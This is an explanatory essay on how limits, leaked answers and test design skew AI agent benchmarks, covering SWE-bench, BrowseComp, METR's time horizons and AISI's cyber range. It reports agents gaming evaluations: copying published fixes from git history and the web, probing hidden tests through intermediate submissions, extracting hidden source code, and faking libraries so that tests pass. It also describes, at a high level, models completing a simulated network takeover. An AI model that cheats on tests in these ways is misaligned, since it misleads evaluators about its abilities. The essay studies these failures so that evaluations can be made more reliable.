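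Two models may also approach the same task differently. In the Terminal-Bench task `bn-fit-modify`, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing standard data science libraries, while others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in functions, which takes far less memory. Both approaches can work with generous limits, but under a tight limit, installing the libraries makes the container run out of memory before the model has written any of the solution.

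The loss therefore depends on which runs the limit kills. If it kills a share *q* of all runs, and a share *a* of those would have succeeded, the score falls by *q* × *a*. When *q* is 6%, the loss ranges from zero, if every killed run would have failed, to six points, if all would have succeeded. The figure of 3.6 points assumes that *a* equals the model's overall success rate of 60%. In Anthropic's experiment, *a* seems to have been much lower for the runs that crashed at 1x.

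Suppose that two models would each solve 60% of tasks with enough memory. One tends to use memory-heavy libraries, and the memory limit kills 10% of its runs. The limit kills only 2% of the other model's runs, and all the killed runs would have succeeded. The scores are then 50% and 58%. Repeating the test does not remove this gap. Discarding the killed runs does not remove it either, because the remaining runs contain too few of each model's successes. Whether the gap is an error depends on the purpose of the test, since using little memory is itself a skill that some users need.

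Benchmark designers can set a limit too low without noticing, because they usually base it on their own solution. In a May revision, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) found that eight of the 89 tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarks as Software* that they raised each binding limit, generally to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading program had been observed to need. This ensures that the task is possible, but an agent can still fail if its equally valid approach needs three times as much as the reference solution.

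### Deadlines and stated limits

Time limits have a similar effect, but they penalise slowness. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time, and up to about 68% did with some harnesses. Some of those runs might have failed anyway. When the researchers extended the limit, however, a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT 5.4 closed, and a 30-point gap with the smaller GPT 5.4 mini shrank to five points, which shows that much of the better harness's apparent advantage had been speed.

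A model can also be slow because of the hardware that serves it. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) gives the example of a small model that finishes a run in ten minutes at 150 tokens per second. A larger model at 30 tokens per second may need an hour for the same number of steps, so with a 30-minute deadline it would fail before its solution could be checked. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its model service responded more slowly under heavy traffic, but has not measured this formally.

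Agents can also adapt to a limit they know about. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. It then retested six models with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at short limits, but at the full limit Fable led by 54.6% to 44.2%. A ranking of the two models is therefore valid only for a stated amount of time.

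In 91% of the full-length runs, the agent submitted its work before the deadline, but the length of the limit still affected the results. The Claude models tended to stop after using about the same share of the time allowed, and they did better when the limit was longer. For these agents, the deadline was partly a guide to how much work to do.

Evaluators need to record both what they told the agent about a limit and what the system enforced. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage a stream of computing jobs, the prompt states that the container has four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. The container's records also list the memory limit, but the system did not enforce it, and measured use could exceed it. An agent that stayed below 8 gigabytes would have been following the prompt, not an enforced limit. The paper warns that anyone who changes the allocation must also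 change the prompt, or agents will plan around the wrong figure.

### AISI's experiments with larger token budgets

A token budget limits how much a model can read, reason and write during a run. In 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined the effect of raising such budgets far above their usual level in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the success rate rose steadily with the budget. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million.

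AISI's estimates of time horizons also rose with the token budget. It used an 80% horizon, which requires a model to succeed four times out of five instead of half the time. On the cyber tasks, the most advanced models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so progress also looked faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder reports corresponding doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

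A fixed budget affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. By this relationship alone, a budget 20 times as large should bring tasks at least 20 times as long within reach. The horizon grew only about sevenfold, which suggests that the agents' skill and reliability also limited them.

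The 14-hour figure is less certain than the two-hour one. AISI explained in earlier work that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, agents succeeded so often on its cyber tasks that it could not calculate a horizon. It also lacked tasks long enough to show how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer. The finding that larger budgets lengthen the horizon does not depend on the exact figure.

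Larger budgets helped more in some tests than in others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report the technical results behind much of the study in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. For five public benchmarks, they compared results at the top of the usual budget range with results at a larger budget they chose.

| Benchmark | Usual upper budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
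|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's summary reports a larger gain on the two software benchmarks because it starts from a lower budget. It gives an improvement of about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. One million is near the bottom of the range evaluators commonly use for Terminal-Bench, and most of the gain comes before the top of that range. The mathematics result is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

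The number of tokens does not fully describe the budget either. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit answers repeatedly, and in one version of the test told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is a separate affordance. It resembles real work when an agent can check its answer by running a program, but an expert facing an open question seldom has anyone to confirm each guess.

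### What a failure under a budget can establish

When an agent fails a task under a token cap, evaluators need evidence that a larger token budget would not have helped before they conclude that the agent cannot solve it.

One source of evidence is the slope of the score as it approaches the cap. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the success rate at a given budget and *g* is the gain, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens. If success rises from 50% to 53% when the budget doubles from 5 million to 10 million tokens, *g* is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. They treat a value below 1 as weak remaining growth. All six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still above that level at the largest budget tested, so their final scores were lower bounds.

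Failed runs ended for different reasons on the two benchmarks. In the version with feedback, about 34% of Terminal-Bench runs failed, and 39% of the failed runs had used up their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 31% of runs failed, but only 1% of those had run out of tokens. In nearly all the rest, the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer until the harness stopped it. More tokens in the same harness would probably have rescued few of these runs, though a better harness might have rescued more.

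AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. On AISI's simulated company network, for instance, no model it tested succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a failure at 2.5 million would have revealed little about any of them. These minimum budgets would need to be revised for new models.

### The argument over budgets

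Cost is the most practical reason for tight limits. At list prices, an attempt at an OWE-Bench task cost an average of $105 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $235 with GPT-6 Astra, so eight attempts at all 26 tasks cost about $22,000 and $49,000. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) estimate that a typical SWE-bench task costs $1 to $10, while a task in their new Challenges series, which has no time or resource limits, costs $1,000 or more. High costs also reduce the number of times evaluators can repeat a test, so a generous budget can produce a higher but less certain score. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) ran each model only once per task, with a two-hour limit, because repeated runs across dozens of models would have been too expensive.

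Tight limits can also keep scores comparable. AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens, while accepting that it understated what models could do, because the cap allowed it to measure horizons and compare them across models. Its later results weaken this argument when the aim is to track progress over time. If newer models make better use of extra tokens, the same low cap understates their ability more than that of older models.

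Some limits match the conditions in which people will use the agent. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of financial research, used low reasoning settings to match services that must answer quickly. Its 60-second limit puts models that make longer, more deliberate series of tool calls at a disadvantage, which is fair if the customer needs an answer within a minute. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave data science agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes, on the grounds that producing a quick first model and improving it step by step are different capabilities. Security tests with low budgets indicate what a poorly funded attacker could achieve.

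Generous limits are easiest to justify when evaluators want to know the most a model could do. A well-funded attacker can use more than 2.5 million tokens, and as prices fall, more people will be able to afford budgets that are now exceptional. For a safety decision, underestimating what a model can do is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. Even a very large budget does not establish an upper bound, because a better harness or a different way of dividing the tokens might raise the score further.

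Benchmark maintainers have begun to loosen limits that they never meant to test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and its maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose resource levels that no longer affect the final results. Under their version numbering, any change in an agent's resources requires new runs, not just new grading. Models still use very different numbers of tokens under looser limits. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion on its leaderboard run and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so a reader who cares about cost needs both the score and the token count.

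McFadyen and colleagues propose that evaluators report success rates over a range of budgets. One set of long runs can provide the rates for every budget up to the runs' limit, because evaluators can look up how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. This saves money, but it works only if agents start work the same way whether their budget is large or small. The OWE-Bench results are a reason for caution when agents know their limits, because some agents pace themselves to fit those limits. Evaluators have to give such an agent a one-hour deadline to find out how it performs under one.

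## Answers within the agent's reach in coding and web search benchmarks

While a tight memory limit can make a capable agent fail, an answer left in the environment can let an agent pass without the skill that the designers meant to measure. This risk is greatest in benchmarks built from real problems, since somebody has already solved each one and the solution is often public.

### Fixes in SWE-bench's version history

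SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that developers reported and later fixed in public software projects. According to OpenAI, a model gets the bug report and the project as it stood before the fix, but does not see the tests that will grade its work.

Each project also came with its git history, a record of saved changes called commits. To set up a task, the benchmark's software restored the project's files to their state just before the bug was fixed, but the history could still contain later commits, including the fix. The maintainers had written code to remove those commits and believed it was sufficient, but some remained. An agent that searched the whole history could find the fix and copy it.

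A 2025 post on SWE-bench's public issue tracker disclosed the leak. The maintainers said it affected a tiny fraction of runs, but the number is uncertain because they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check the records of earlier runs. They had read many records without noticing the problem, and thought only recent models had begun to use the leak.

The maintainers repaired SWE-bench by removing later commits from its container images, and cleaned the images further in early 2026. These changes did not help those still using older copies, including Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. In 9% of the runs, the agent found the later fix in the project's history and extracted it.

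Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual. The designers of SWE-bench Multilingual had removed other branches of the history but left version labels that could still lead to the solution. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that in all four agent benchmarks Poolside used to test its Laguna models, agents could look for the solution in leaked history or on the web.

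### How much a leaked fix adds to a score

In Cursor's audit, the web leaked answers far more often than the repository's history did. In 57% of the runs, Opus 4.8 found the accepted change or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. An AI auditor classified the runs without access to the pass/fail results. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and the network restricted, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Counting every retrieved fix in the original runs as a failure would have given a score of about 32% (87.1% × 0.37). Retrieved fixes therefore made up about 55 points of the original score, but closing the leaks removed only 14. Assuming the restrictions changed nothing else, about three-quarters of the successes with retrieved fixes did not depend on the leak.

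*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar proportion from the same benchmark. A frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). It may have failed some of the other 114 by chance, since agents do not solve the same tasks every time. In a separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, evaluators blocked the leaks, and one model then failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. Chance could explain changes in both directions, but not such a large imbalance.

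Copying an answer is therefore poor evidence that an agent could not have produced it. It also distorts comparisons, because models differ in how often they look for answers and how much they gain. Jain gives these results for SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Standard test | Restricted test | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
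| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by almost three points on the standard test and trails it by more than four on the restricted one. Cursor has a commercial interest in Composer, but this result is unfavorable to its product. Composer's 20.7-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro was the largest in the study.

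Opus 4.8 appears to have gained almost 15 points over Opus 4.6 on the standard test but only six on the restricted one, so estimates of progress also depend on which test is used. The gaps between standard and restricted scores depend partly on the instructions. Jain found that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

Small details of the environment can also prompt an agent to look for an existing solution. In one task, the agent had to fix an old bug in the program jq. The container had a later version of jq installed, which already included the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and began to search for the solution. An evaluator listing the container's contents could easily have regarded that copy of jq as a harmless tool.

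### Questions and answers on the live web

The 1,266 web search questions in BrowseComp have short answers that are easy to check, but finding them usually means combining clues from several pages. While searching, an agent may come across a page that gives away the answer to a question, which lets it answer without following the clues.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results after improving the software that looks for what it calls "unintended solutions". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the changes, and the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has similar corrections.

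| Model and setup | Flagged answers | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 5 were still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

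All the corrections are smaller than one point, far below the differences that Cursor found for Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5. However, they do not measure the full rate of leaked answers, because for the single-agent runs, the counts include only answers that the earlier software had missed, and Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring configuration.

Agents may find leaked answers mainly on harder questions, perhaps because they search longer. Sonnet answered about 82% of all questions correctly, so if the 11 flagged questions had been typical, it should have answered about nine of them correctly on the rerun, but it answered only five. The sample is small, but a result this low would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. If the flagged questions are harder, evaluators who discard those runs would overestimate the agent's skill. Marking them all wrong would underestimate it, since Sonnet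 still solved five on the rerun and Opus solved eight.

To prevent leaks on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks a list of sites in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Another Claude model checks every record for signs that the agent found material about the exam. People review the cases it flags, and Anthropic marks confirmed ones as incorrect. An improved check later found three more cases among the exam's 2,500 questions, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The blocklist covers only leaks that somebody has already found, and anyone can publish new ones at any time.

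### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A few leaked answers barely change an average over 1,266 questions, but they can greatly change a measure that depends on a small number of difficult tasks, such as METR's 50% time horizon (the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time).

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, for example, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code from the environment that described the expected answer. An evaluator could reasonably allow intermediate submissions so that an agent can get feedback on unfinished work, and include the source code to make the task run, but neither was supposed to disclose the answer.

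The horizon can depend on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and it solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If the evaluators count the cheating attempts as failures, the success rate is 30% and the horizon must be shorter than 16 hours. If they count them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon must be longer. If they discard them, three of the remaining six attempts succeeded, which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours. When an agent cheats on the longest tasks, there may not be any longer ones to limit the estimate.

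GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates differed by a factor of more than 20:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust, because the result depended heavily on which attempts it detected as cheating and how it scored them. Counting those attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it may have been unable to do, while discarding them leaves gaps in the data on long tasks. Counting them as failures assumes the model would not have solved any of those tasks without cheating.

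The results from SWE-Bench Pro suggest that the last assumption is too strict, because most of the solutions the agent copied there were for tasks it could solve anyway. That proportion may not hold for METR's longest tasks, which are closer to the limit of the model's ability. It can be much lower, as it was on BrowseComp, where Sonnet gave five correct answers out of 11. METR could find out by closing the openings and rerunning the affected tasks, but its post reports no such test.

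To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, METR relied not on the time horizon but on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

### Removing history and closing the network

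The simplest way to keep leaked fixes out of a project's history is to delete the whole history. Cursor replaces it with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original for grading. This also removes earlier commits, which programmers often consult to find out when a fault appeared or why somebody wrote a line in a certain way, so the test cannot measure how well an agent uses that evidence. Superconductor, a software company, instead keeps the history up to the task's starting point and removes what came later. This keeps the test closer to real work, but the company has to find and remove every way the agent could reach the later commits.

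Even when the log is clean, the environment may contain other copies of the solution. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that recovered missing code from files left by an earlier build and from a second source directory. The researchers removed both, along with installed copies of the projects that the agents had to change. They found the problem in both testing and training. In training, an agent rewarded for copying may learn to do it more often.

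Closing the network is more thorough. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs on the revised SWE-Bench Pro, and in 25 of those runs it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. Dan and colleagues now let the sandbox contact only the service that runs the model. This stops the downloads but also cuts the agent off from documentation and software libraries it might legitimately need. Cursor's restrictions are looser and allow downloads from approved package registries, which leaves more outside material within reach.

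With the network closed, some agents could not download a library they needed, so they altered or faked one in the sandbox, outside the project. Their solutions passed when the tests ran there. Dan and colleagues caught these cases by copying only the agent's changes to the project into a fresh container and rerunning the tests, which then failed. Without this step, closing the network would have replaced one source of false passes with another. This method still cannot catch a fake library that an agent includes in the project itself, so evaluators also have to inspect the changes.

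Answers can appear in the task instructions. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose descriptions revealed details of the solution or the tests. They rewrote 18 and discarded four. As part of a wider review, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults. Whenever they edited a description, another engineer who had not seen the original solution had to solve the task from the new text.

On the revised benchmark, with the network closed, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks. These conditions prevent most copying from the environment but not copying from memory. The projects and their fixes were public before developers trained the models, so a model may have memorized some of the fixes, and removing files from the container doesn't stop it from recalling them.

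The tests may also accept solutions that do not work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that a wrong fix could pass the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the revised benchmark. One fix was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. This does not show that Opus 5 exploited these weaknesses, but closing the network would not have prevented it from doing so.

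### A fixed collection in place of the live web

Evaluators who cut off web access in a search test must give the agent something else to search. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp supplied only questions and answers, so they first had to find pages that supported each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions with their answers and asked it to search for evidence. It found none for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download every page it cited. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 and approved 830.

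A collection containing only relevant pages would have made the search too easy. The researchers therefore broke each question into about seven simpler searches and added pages from the results. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about six supporting documents and 76 distracting ones per question.

Because every agent searches the same documents, evaluators can change the search tool and measure the effect. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a traditional tool that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer one that compares meanings. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with the traditional tool, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the supporting documents.

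The 436 missing questions, a third of the original set, include some for which o3 found no evidence and some that depend on pages the researchers could not download. A score on the remaining questions may therefore overestimate how well an agent would do on the full set. The fixed collection also prevents evaluators from observing whether an agent would find a good source that the researchers missed, notice that a page was out of date, or cope with a site that blocks automated visitors.

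When the test environment is cut off from the live web, the evaluator cannot see whether an agent would look for the benchmark's answers online, or what it would do if it came across them. The evaluator also cannot test whether the agent would show restraint toward outside systems, because the agent has no way to post a message or submit a form on a real site.

Chen and colleagues tested whether 100,000 documents were enough by expanding the collection to about 9.8 million and rerunning two of the weaker agents. The better search tool stayed ahead, so they concluded the original size was sufficient. But the size of its lead changed considerably. With the model Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6.9 points in the small collection to 1.7 in the large one. The small collection may be adequate for ranking search tools, but it is less reliable for estimating how much a better tool would help on the web.

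A later version uses a much larger collection, assembled independently of the questions. According to *CORE* (2026), the collection contains about 553 million documents, and the benchmark keeps only questions whose answers the documents support at each step. This makes the search more realistic, but the benchmark still includes nothing that changes or responds to the agent.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that a fixed collection alone does not test whether an agent's performance holds up elsewhere. They suggest testing the same agent under several conditions, such as on the live web and on copies of the web from different dates. If the live and fixed results differed greatly, evaluators would still need to read the records to find out why, since leaks, newer pages and a better search engine could all contribute.

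### Whether finding the answer counts as a skill

One objection to closing these leaks is that a test without the web and a full project history may underestimate the value of an agent that people will use with both. A good programmer who finds that somebody has already fixed a bug will use that fix, and an agent that writes a new one may be wasting time.

The objection is sound when the agent will have the same access in real use. If a company wants an agent to apply published fixes to older versions of its software, finding the right fix is part of the job, and the test should include access to it. Jain accepts that broad access can be part of a task, and asks evaluators to decide which behaviour they want to measure and to describe the setup when they report results.

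Most work on new bugs offers no such opportunity, because nobody has written the fix yet. Let *f* be the share of an agent's future tasks for which a solution is available to copy. If *o* is its success rate with open access to solutions and *s* its rate without that access, its expected success rate is

*f* × *o* + (1 − *f*) × *s*.

This calculation assumes that future tasks are otherwise like those in the benchmark. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, the standard score *o* is 87.1% and the restricted score *s* is 73.0%. If one bug in ten has a published fix, the expected rate is 74.4%, much closer to the restricted score. The expected rate would equal the standard score only if every bug had a published fix. By the same calculation, Composer 2.5 would do better than Opus 4.6 on tasks like those in SWE-bench Multilingual only if more than about 61% of them had fixes that the agents could find.

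Crediting an agent for finding a page that gives away a BrowseComp answer would overstate its ability to assemble evidence. BrowseComp is supposed to measure searching, which makes the case for credit seem stronger, but such pages usually exist because somebody wrote about the benchmark. When a person asks a new question, the agent will rarely find a page that lists the question beside its answer, so it will have to assemble the evidence itself.

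GPT-5.6 Sol's methods may also have required skill. An evaluator studying computer security could design a test of whether a model can extract hidden source code. But that ability does not show that the model can complete a software project that would take a person 270 hours, which is how a reader would understand a 270-hour time horizon.

Cursor prefers to build evaluations from private projects, so that agents can use the web and the project's history as they would at work without finding a published fix. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for impossible requirements or weak tests the way Dan and colleagues checked the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

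## A simulated company network without defenders: UK AISI's "The Last Ones"

Leaked answers make a test easier than the work it represents, and so does leaving out obstacles the agent would face in real life. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network where nobody tries to stop the intruder. Two AI models had taken over the whole network by May 2026, but how much this reveals about real attacks depends on what the network lacks.

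The range has about 20 computers (hosts) in four separate sections of the network (subnets). The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Experts build the ranges by hand and arrange the vulnerabilities in a sequence, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

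### From hidden text to whole networks

AISI's earlier security tests were mostly capture-the-flag tasks, which are easy to grade because a program only has to check whether the agent found the hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why the institute wanted something more. A typical capture-the-flag task has a few containers that can all connect to one another, so an agent can quickly map the whole environment. The task rarely contains false leads and often tests skills only on Linux. In a cyber range, the agent may have to explore for a long time, back out of dead ends and use a clue from one part of the network in another.

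AISI considered building its ranges from containers with added network rules, but chose virtual machines on dedicated servers. These let the ranges include Windows computers, ordinary commercial software with known faults, and realistic firewalls between subnets.

Ghanem also wanted the ranges to include defensive monitoring, and said an agent's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would check. The ranges used for AISI's 2026 results did not yet have such monitoring. He suspected good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

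### How partial progress counts

AISI counts the steps an agent completes in each run and averages the counts, because a score that recorded only completed attacks would give the same zero to an agent that stopped at step 2 and one that stopped at step 31. McFadyen and colleagues express the same measure as a share of the 32 steps, so an agent that completes 16 scores 50%. The agent doesn't see this score and learns only whether it has finished the whole task.

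The 32 steps form a chain, so an agent that cannot pass step 12 gets no chance to show whether it could do step 20. The same problem affects AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office technology and failed to complete the attack. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment.

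A chain also turns small differences in reliability into large differences in completion rate. If an agent passes each step with the same probability *s*, it completes all 32 with probability *s*³². A completion rate of 30% requires *s* to be about 96.3%, and 60% requires about 98.4%. In practice, the steps differ in difficulty, and one hard step may cause most of the failures.

Evaluators cannot tell from the step count why an agent stopped. In July, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The agent may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan. Evaluators would have to read the records of the run or test the step separately to find out.

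### Results from April to July 2026

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower".

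| Model | Range | Reported | Attempts completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | April | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

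A Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results, and it works even with few attempts. After three successes in ten attempts, the true rate could be as low as one in nine or as high as three in five. Even the low figure is well above zero, so success at the attack is not very rare for these agents.

The intervals are too wide to rank the two checkpoints. If both had the same true success rate and nine successes between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur by chance about 37% of the time. AISI's statement that the newer checkpoint was stronger therefore needs support from its other results, including "Cooling Tower". The difference between six successes and Opus 4.6's none is much clearer, since one that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the true rates were equal.

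Mythos Preview averaged about 22 steps per run in April, against 16 for Opus 4.6, but about four-fifths of that gap comes from the three Mythos Preview runs that completed all 32 steps. Those three account for 96 of the model's roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6, so the difference in averages overstates how much further a typical run got.

All these intervals cover only chance variation between attempts on the same network, so a 30% success rate on "The Last Ones" does not mean the model could take over 30% of small companies. To estimate that share, AISI would need to test the model on a sample of different networks. It had published results on only two ranges by May, and in July it treated its range results as weaker evidence than its larger set of narrow security tasks.

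The July results covered two downloadable models. GLM-5.2 got about as far on "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A full-length run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore afford many more attempts with a weaker model, but they help only if the model has some chance of succeeding.

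### What the network lacks

AISI says the simulated network lacks active defenders, defensive tools, and penalties for actions that would set off security alerts. Each omission, for a different reason, makes the score too high as a guide to how well an agent would attack a well-defended company.

Active defenders are people, or AI agents working for them, who respond to an intrusion. They can disconnect a computer, change stolen passwords or close off the attacker's way in. A long chain of steps gives them many opportunities. If they had a 2% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, and one detection ended the attack, an attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed 52% of the time (0.98³²). A 30% completion rate would then fall to about 16%, or to about 6% if the chance of detection were 5% per step. These probabilities are invented, but they show that even defenders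 who miss nearly every step could greatly reduce the score.

Defensive tools can interfere with an attack even when nobody is watching. Antivirus software may block a program that would have run in the range, and monitoring software on each computer may report unusual activity. A method that completes a step in "The Last Ones" could therefore fail on a real company's computer, and the agent would need the skill to find another method.

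The test doesn't penalize agents for triggering alerts, so an agent can search every host as often as it likes. The score therefore overstates how well the agent would do in attacks that must stay hidden, though this matters less for an attacker who can finish before anyone responds. The records are also a poor guide to how conspicuous the agent would be elsewhere, because an agent that knew alerts counted against it might choose slower and quieter methods. Adding a penalty would lower the score, but it would also test a different skill.

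The range also gives the agent its first access to the network. This is the right starting point for studying what happens after a break-in, but it overestimates how well the agent could carry out a whole attack, because the agent would first have to get in. The designers also guarantee a complete route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

Other features of the test lower the score. The agent works alone, while a real attacker could help it past an obstacle. Ghanem describes AISI sessions in which a person does this by giving the agent hints between its actions. A criminal can also try many companies and abandon the ones that resist, whereas the agent in the range has only one target. AISI also expected its limit of 100 million tokens per run to lower scores. The completion rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the danger of real attacks in general.

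### The claim that a completed run supports

A completed run of "The Last Ones" is direct evidence that the model can chain all 32 steps in a small, vulnerable and undefended network when given access, AISI's harness and the same token budget. It also tentatively suggests that the model could attack similar networks, since the individual steps represent things attackers do elsewhere.

In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access. This went slightly further than the evidence, because a weakly defended company may still have antivirus software or an employee who reads alerts, and the range had neither. In May, AISI described the ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks", which matches the evidence more closely. In both posts, it said that the results did not settle how the models would do against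 well-defended systems.

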